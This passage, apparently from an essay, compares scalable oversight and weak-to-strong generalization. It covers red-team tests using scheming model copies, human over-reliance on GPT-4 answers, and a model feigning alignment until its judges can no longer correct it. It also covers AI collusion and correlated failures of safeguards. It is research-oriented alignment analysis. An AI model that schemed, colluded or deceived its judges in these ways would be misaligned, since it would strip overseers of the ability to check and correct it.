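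The main practical benefit of a single agenda would be shared tests, and Radhakrishnan proposes two. The first is a sandwiching experiment that assumes the model isn't working against its developers. Researchers hide the correct answers and try any combination of methods to get the best performance. The second assumes the model is scheming. A red team prepares copies of the model that try to defeat the method, and a blue team has to get good results from those copies.

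Radhakrishnan also suggests a way to delay relying on weak judges. Developers could train a model on hard problems in a field where people can check the work reliably, such as designing secure cryptographic protocols, and hope that good behaviour carries over to a field where they can't, such as alignment research. Radhakrishnan expects this to be easier than the usual idea of training a model on easy problems and hoping that it does well on hard ones, but warns that a scheming model could tell the two fields apart.

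When the post appeared, there was a practical reason to keep the two lines of research separate. A weak model has to follow instructions to take part in a debate, but weak-to-strong experiments are most interesting when the weak model is far behind the strong one. In 2023, few models were both capable enough to debate and weak enough for these experiments. The obstacle is smaller now, because in 2025 Lang and colleagues got useful labels from a 7-billion-parameter model that had trained on debates.

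In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Jan Leike reaches a similar conclusion and lists eight ways to combine the two approaches. For example, developers could collect human verdicts on debates and train their strongest model to extend those verdicts to new debates. They could also split a task into parts that can't be split further, and use weak-to-strong training only for those parts. Or they could train a model with one approach and check it with the other, which keeps the check somewhat independent of the training.

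Leike's rough arithmetic is the clearest argument for using several methods. He wants to align models that have up to 10,000 times the effective pre-training compute of a human-level model, a gap of four orders of magnitude (OOMs). He guesses that simple weak-to-strong training might cover one OOM, and that another one or two might be covered because evaluating work is easier than doing it. Scalable oversight and other techniques would have to cover the last one or two. He presents these numbers as an illustration. The gains add up only if they don't overlap, and they may overlap a good deal if every method starts from the same people's judgments.

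### The case for keeping them apart

In the lecture slides *Scalable Reward Learning*, Peter Hase writes that scalable oversight is meant to "improve our evaluation ability", while in weak-to-strong generalization the model has to "just generalize correctly".

This affects what developers can check. If they use debate to get a better verdict on the Syme question, they can compare the verdict with the official answer before training anything. If they rely on generalization, they expect some of the labels to be wrong and have to train the model before they can find out whether it learned the task. On questions without known answers, they may never find out. Leike calls this a "leap of faith" and says he is not a fan. He adds that a superhuman model would probably understand when its developers were taking that leap, and that this would be a natural moment for it to turn on them. He therefore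 prefers to use weak-to-strong training to check other methods or to reduce the human feedback they need.

The approaches also differ in how well they are expected to work if the model is scheming. Radhakrishnan couldn't see how to become confident that weak-to-strong techniques would work on such a model, but didn't consider this fatal. The red-team test may be unfair to techniques that examine a model's internals, because the red team must be allowed to reshape those internals in ways a real scheming model probably couldn't. A reader of Radhakrishnan's post went further and expected that no weak-to-strong technique could pass such a test, but that some scalable oversight techniques would.

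The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Radhakrishnan and Leike show that developers can combine the approaches and test them on the same tasks. But success with one approach is very little evidence that the other works. People judging debates well in an experiment doesn't show whether a model would copy their remaining mistakes, and a high PGR with a small model as supervisor doesn't show that a person can follow a critic's objection.

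### What people do with a model's answer

All the methods depend on human judgment at some point, and people often judge an answer after seeing what a capable model thinks. Recchia and colleagues studied how this affects them. In the second of their two experiments, 106 freelancers based in the UK answered 48 two-choice questions on the same subjects as in the first, such as surgery and the invented language Lojban. They did the following for each question:

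1. They gave a probability for each answer before seeing anything else.
2. They read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, knowing that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and gave new probabilities. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions.
3. They spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI tools, recorded their screens, and gave final probabilities.

The researchers also gave guidance to about half of the participants, chosen at random. This guidance was a list of questions GPT-4 had written that might help someone check its answer, such as what a particular Lojban word means.

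| | Accuracy | Standard deviation between people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer, copied every time | 75% | – |
| People who saw GPT-4's answer | 74% | 4 points |
| People who also had its guidance | 73% | 6 points |
| Ten people with a search engine and no AI | 73% | 12 points |

The last column may be more informative than the averages. Most people who saw GPT-4's answers scored close to GPT-4, while the ten people without AI had widely varying scores. Two of those ten scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people who had seen the answers. Another two scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the model's answer may have helped weak researchers and held back strong ones, although ten people are too few to be sure.

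Online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer on average, even when the answer was wrong. Someone who weighs evidence well can be misled by the evidence on one question, but over many questions, learning more should make them less confident in wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues attribute the result to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. A participant who verified one of GPT-4's claims may have taken this as support for its conclusion. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have made mistakes on questions where the evidence online is also misleading, and the study can't fully separate the two explanations.

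Guidance slightly lowered accuracy in the first wave. It made people less inclined to trust GPT-4 when it was right, but no less inclined when it was wrong. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested questions would have helped a non-expert, so better guidance might help. In a second wave, the researchers offered 39 people $15 for each correct answer. Guidance no longer lowered accuracy, but it didn't raise it, and people still became more confident in wrong answers.

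In the first experiment, 192 people talked to a GPT-3.5 model. The conversation multiplied the odds they assigned to the model's original answer by about 4.5 when that answer was right and by about 2.2 when it was wrong. Reading arguments for both answers beforehand reduced the overall effect from a factor of about 5 to about 3. But the people who read them gave less accurate final probabilities on average, because a model that is right three times out of four usually deserves some trust.

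These results are consistent with a review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, which Recchia and colleagues cite. In those experiments, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two did alone. When the AI was better alone, adding a person usually lowered performance.

### What the bias would do to each method

For debate, Recchia and colleagues suggest hiding from the judge which answer the model prefers. This is possible when researchers assign the two sides, but not when a solver proposes an answer and a critic attacks it, as in the training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, because the judge sees which answer the solver chose. Recchia and colleagues also warn that judges may guess the model's preference. A judge deciding whether a powerful model is trustworthy can easily predict that it will claim to be, and may start out inclined to believe it.

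In amplification, the person could avoid some of the bias by answering a few of the smaller questions before reading the model's answers. This would take time, and doing it for most of the questions would lose the benefit of having help.

In the second experiment, as in recursive reward modelling, a model helps people evaluate an answer. The guidance failed, which shows that plausible help isn't always useful. However, GPT-4 was only prompted to write the guidance, while recursive reward modelling would train the assistant on whether people found it helpful. That training might produce better questions, or it might only produce questions that people like.

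In a sandwiching experiment, the bias would affect when non-experts decide to stop. Those who become more confident the longer they check will tend to approve the model too early.

Help from a model could make people's labels more accurate and still harm weak-to-strong training. A strong student does best when its supervisor's mistakes are hard to copy. If people label questions after reading the model's answers, many of their mistakes will be the model's own, which are the easiest ones for it to learn. The student could then have less chance of surpassing its labels. The hybrids that Radhakrishnan and Leike propose carry this risk, which researchers could test by comparing assisted and unassisted labels of equal accuracy.

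In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a scalable oversight method had beaten open consultancy when the judges were human and the consultant was a modern frontier model. Elasky and colleagues later reported gains over open consultancy, but they used models as judges.

### Whether the right rewards produce the right aims

Even if developers solved all these problems, and the judge rewarded every correct answer, including the one about Syme, two different models could earn full marks. One aims to tell the truth, while the other aims at something else and tells the truth because this earns rewards and avoids correction. Better judges directly help with the problem of rewarding what developers want, which researchers call "outer alignment". They don't directly help with "inner alignment", the problem of getting a model that actually aims at what developers want.

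Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that building superintelligent AI would be disastrous, debated scalable oversight with Geoffrey Irving for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky began by saying he expected aligning superintelligence to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions". Irving signalled strong disagreement with his hand, as the two had agreed to do.

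*The Problem* (Bensinger and colleagues, 2025), an essay Yudkowsky co-wrote, makes the wider argument that a superintelligence would very likely have goals, that these would very likely be the wrong goals, and that the expected result of building one with anything like current methods is human extinction.

A serious challenge to scalable oversight is that a judge can reward only what a model does, and many different aims would lead to the same behaviour in training. A model far more capable than its judges could work out that it is in training and behave as they want. Its real aims might show only once the judges could no longer correct them. Better oversight could make things worse by giving developers confidence in a system whose aims they still don't know.

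*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which Irving co-wrote, calls debate promising for solving "part of the alignment problem" for superintelligence, so his side of the argument doesn't require debate to solve all of it. Even outer alignment depends on the safety case's other conditions, such as good human input.

The best defence of this work is that if judges reward false answers whenever the truth is hard to check, training will push a model towards deceiving them in those cases, however good its aims were at the start. Reliable rewards remove that pressure. If training continues while the model is in use, a model with unintended aims has to keep doing honest work or risk correction. This does not protect against a single disastrous act, which is why the safety case covers only low-stakes work.

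Reliable rewards seem necessary but not sufficient, though how reliable they must be depends on whether weak-to-strong generalization works. That method assumes a model can learn the right thing from rewards or labels that are partly wrong. If this is true, the rewards may sometimes be wrong, as long as they have no systematic errors that a model would learn to exploit.

The main disagreement is then about how likely a model is to develop the wrong aims under good rewards, and whether companies would limit it to work where mistakes are tolerable. Experiments in which researchers tell a model to lie can't settle the first question, because they test whether judges catch a lie, not whether a model would choose to tell one. Current models may not be a good guide either. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Irving himself predicted a "phase shift" as models move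 beyond human intelligence.

According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, who helped invent both debate and amplification, thinks better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models. But he doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence.

Leike suggests making dishonesty harder by combining many checks. Developers could compare a model's answer with its answers to parts of the question, its own critiques, the answers of a copy that had weak-to-strong training, and what they understand of its internals. A model that passed every check would be either honest or "an incredibly consistent liar". Each new check raises the ability a model needs to lie successfully, so developers would have to add checks faster than their models improve. The checks also have to differ enough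 that a single lie doesn't pass them all.

### Whether the methods fail together

Dung and Mai (2025) examine this last condition in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Many AI developers now plan to use several imperfect safeguards in the hope that at least one will hold. If ten safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they all fail in the same conditions, the chance is still 10%.

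Even a partial overlap removes most of the benefit. Suppose three methods each fail 10% of the time. In 5% of cases some shared weakness defeats all of them, and their other failures are independent. The chance that all three fail is

0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05 / 0.95)³ ≈ 0.0501

or about one in 20. If all their failures were independent, it would be one in 1,000. Adding more methods with the same shared weakness could never bring the figure below 5%.

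Dung and Mai considered seven conditions in which an alignment technique might fail and assessed which techniques each one threatens. Their analysis includes three of the five programmes:

| Condition | Debate | Amplification | Weak-to-strong training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost in money or performance | Unclear | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable |
| AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable | Vulnerable |
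| Models start pretending to be aligned early in training | Not vulnerable | Disputed | Vulnerable |
| AI systems collude | Vulnerable | Disputed | Vulnerable |
| Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, causes wider misbehaviour | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Evaluating work isn't much easier than doing it | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Good behaviour in training leads to dangerous behaviour elsewhere | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |

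The two entries are marked "disputed" because the paper contradicts itself. Its summary table lists amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but according to the text, the AI systems working on separate parts of a question may be prone to both. The text seems right, since nothing in the method stops a model from giving a false answer to its part of the question.

Every condition that clearly threatens debate also threatens weak-to-strong training, so a developer who used both would have much less protection than two independent safeguards would give. Amplification looks more independent, but Dung and Mai assume that it would teach a model its abilities without ordinary pre-training. The closest large project, in which OpenAI trained GPT-3 to summarise books, began with a pre-trained model. A system built that way could have the same problems as debate and weak-to-strong training.

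Some of Dung and Mai's other judgments are also open to question. They say weak-to-strong training fails if evaluation isn't easier than doing the work, but Burns and colleagues think it could be useful in that situation. Dung and Mai also consider debate safe from early deception because honest strategies win in theory, but that depends on training finding those strategies, and a deceptive model might withhold its best arguments. They emphasise that their analysis is exploratory, and counting conditions doesn't show how likely each one is.

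Their analysis doesn't cover recursive reward modelling, but because that method uses RLHF at each level, it would probably share most of RLHF's weaknesses, including its dependence on evaluation being easier than doing the work. Sandwiching shouldn't count as a safeguard, since it can reveal a weakness in another method but doesn't stop a model from doing anything.

Dung and Mai argue that developers should often choose a safeguard that fails under different conditions from their other safeguards over a more reliable one that fails under the same conditions. They recommend pairing debate with representation engineering, a method from outside the five programmes. It finds patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and changes them. In their analysis, the only condition that clearly threatens both methods is good behaviour in training leading to dangerous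 behaviour elsewhere. Nobody has yet shown that the two work well together in a state-of-the-art model.
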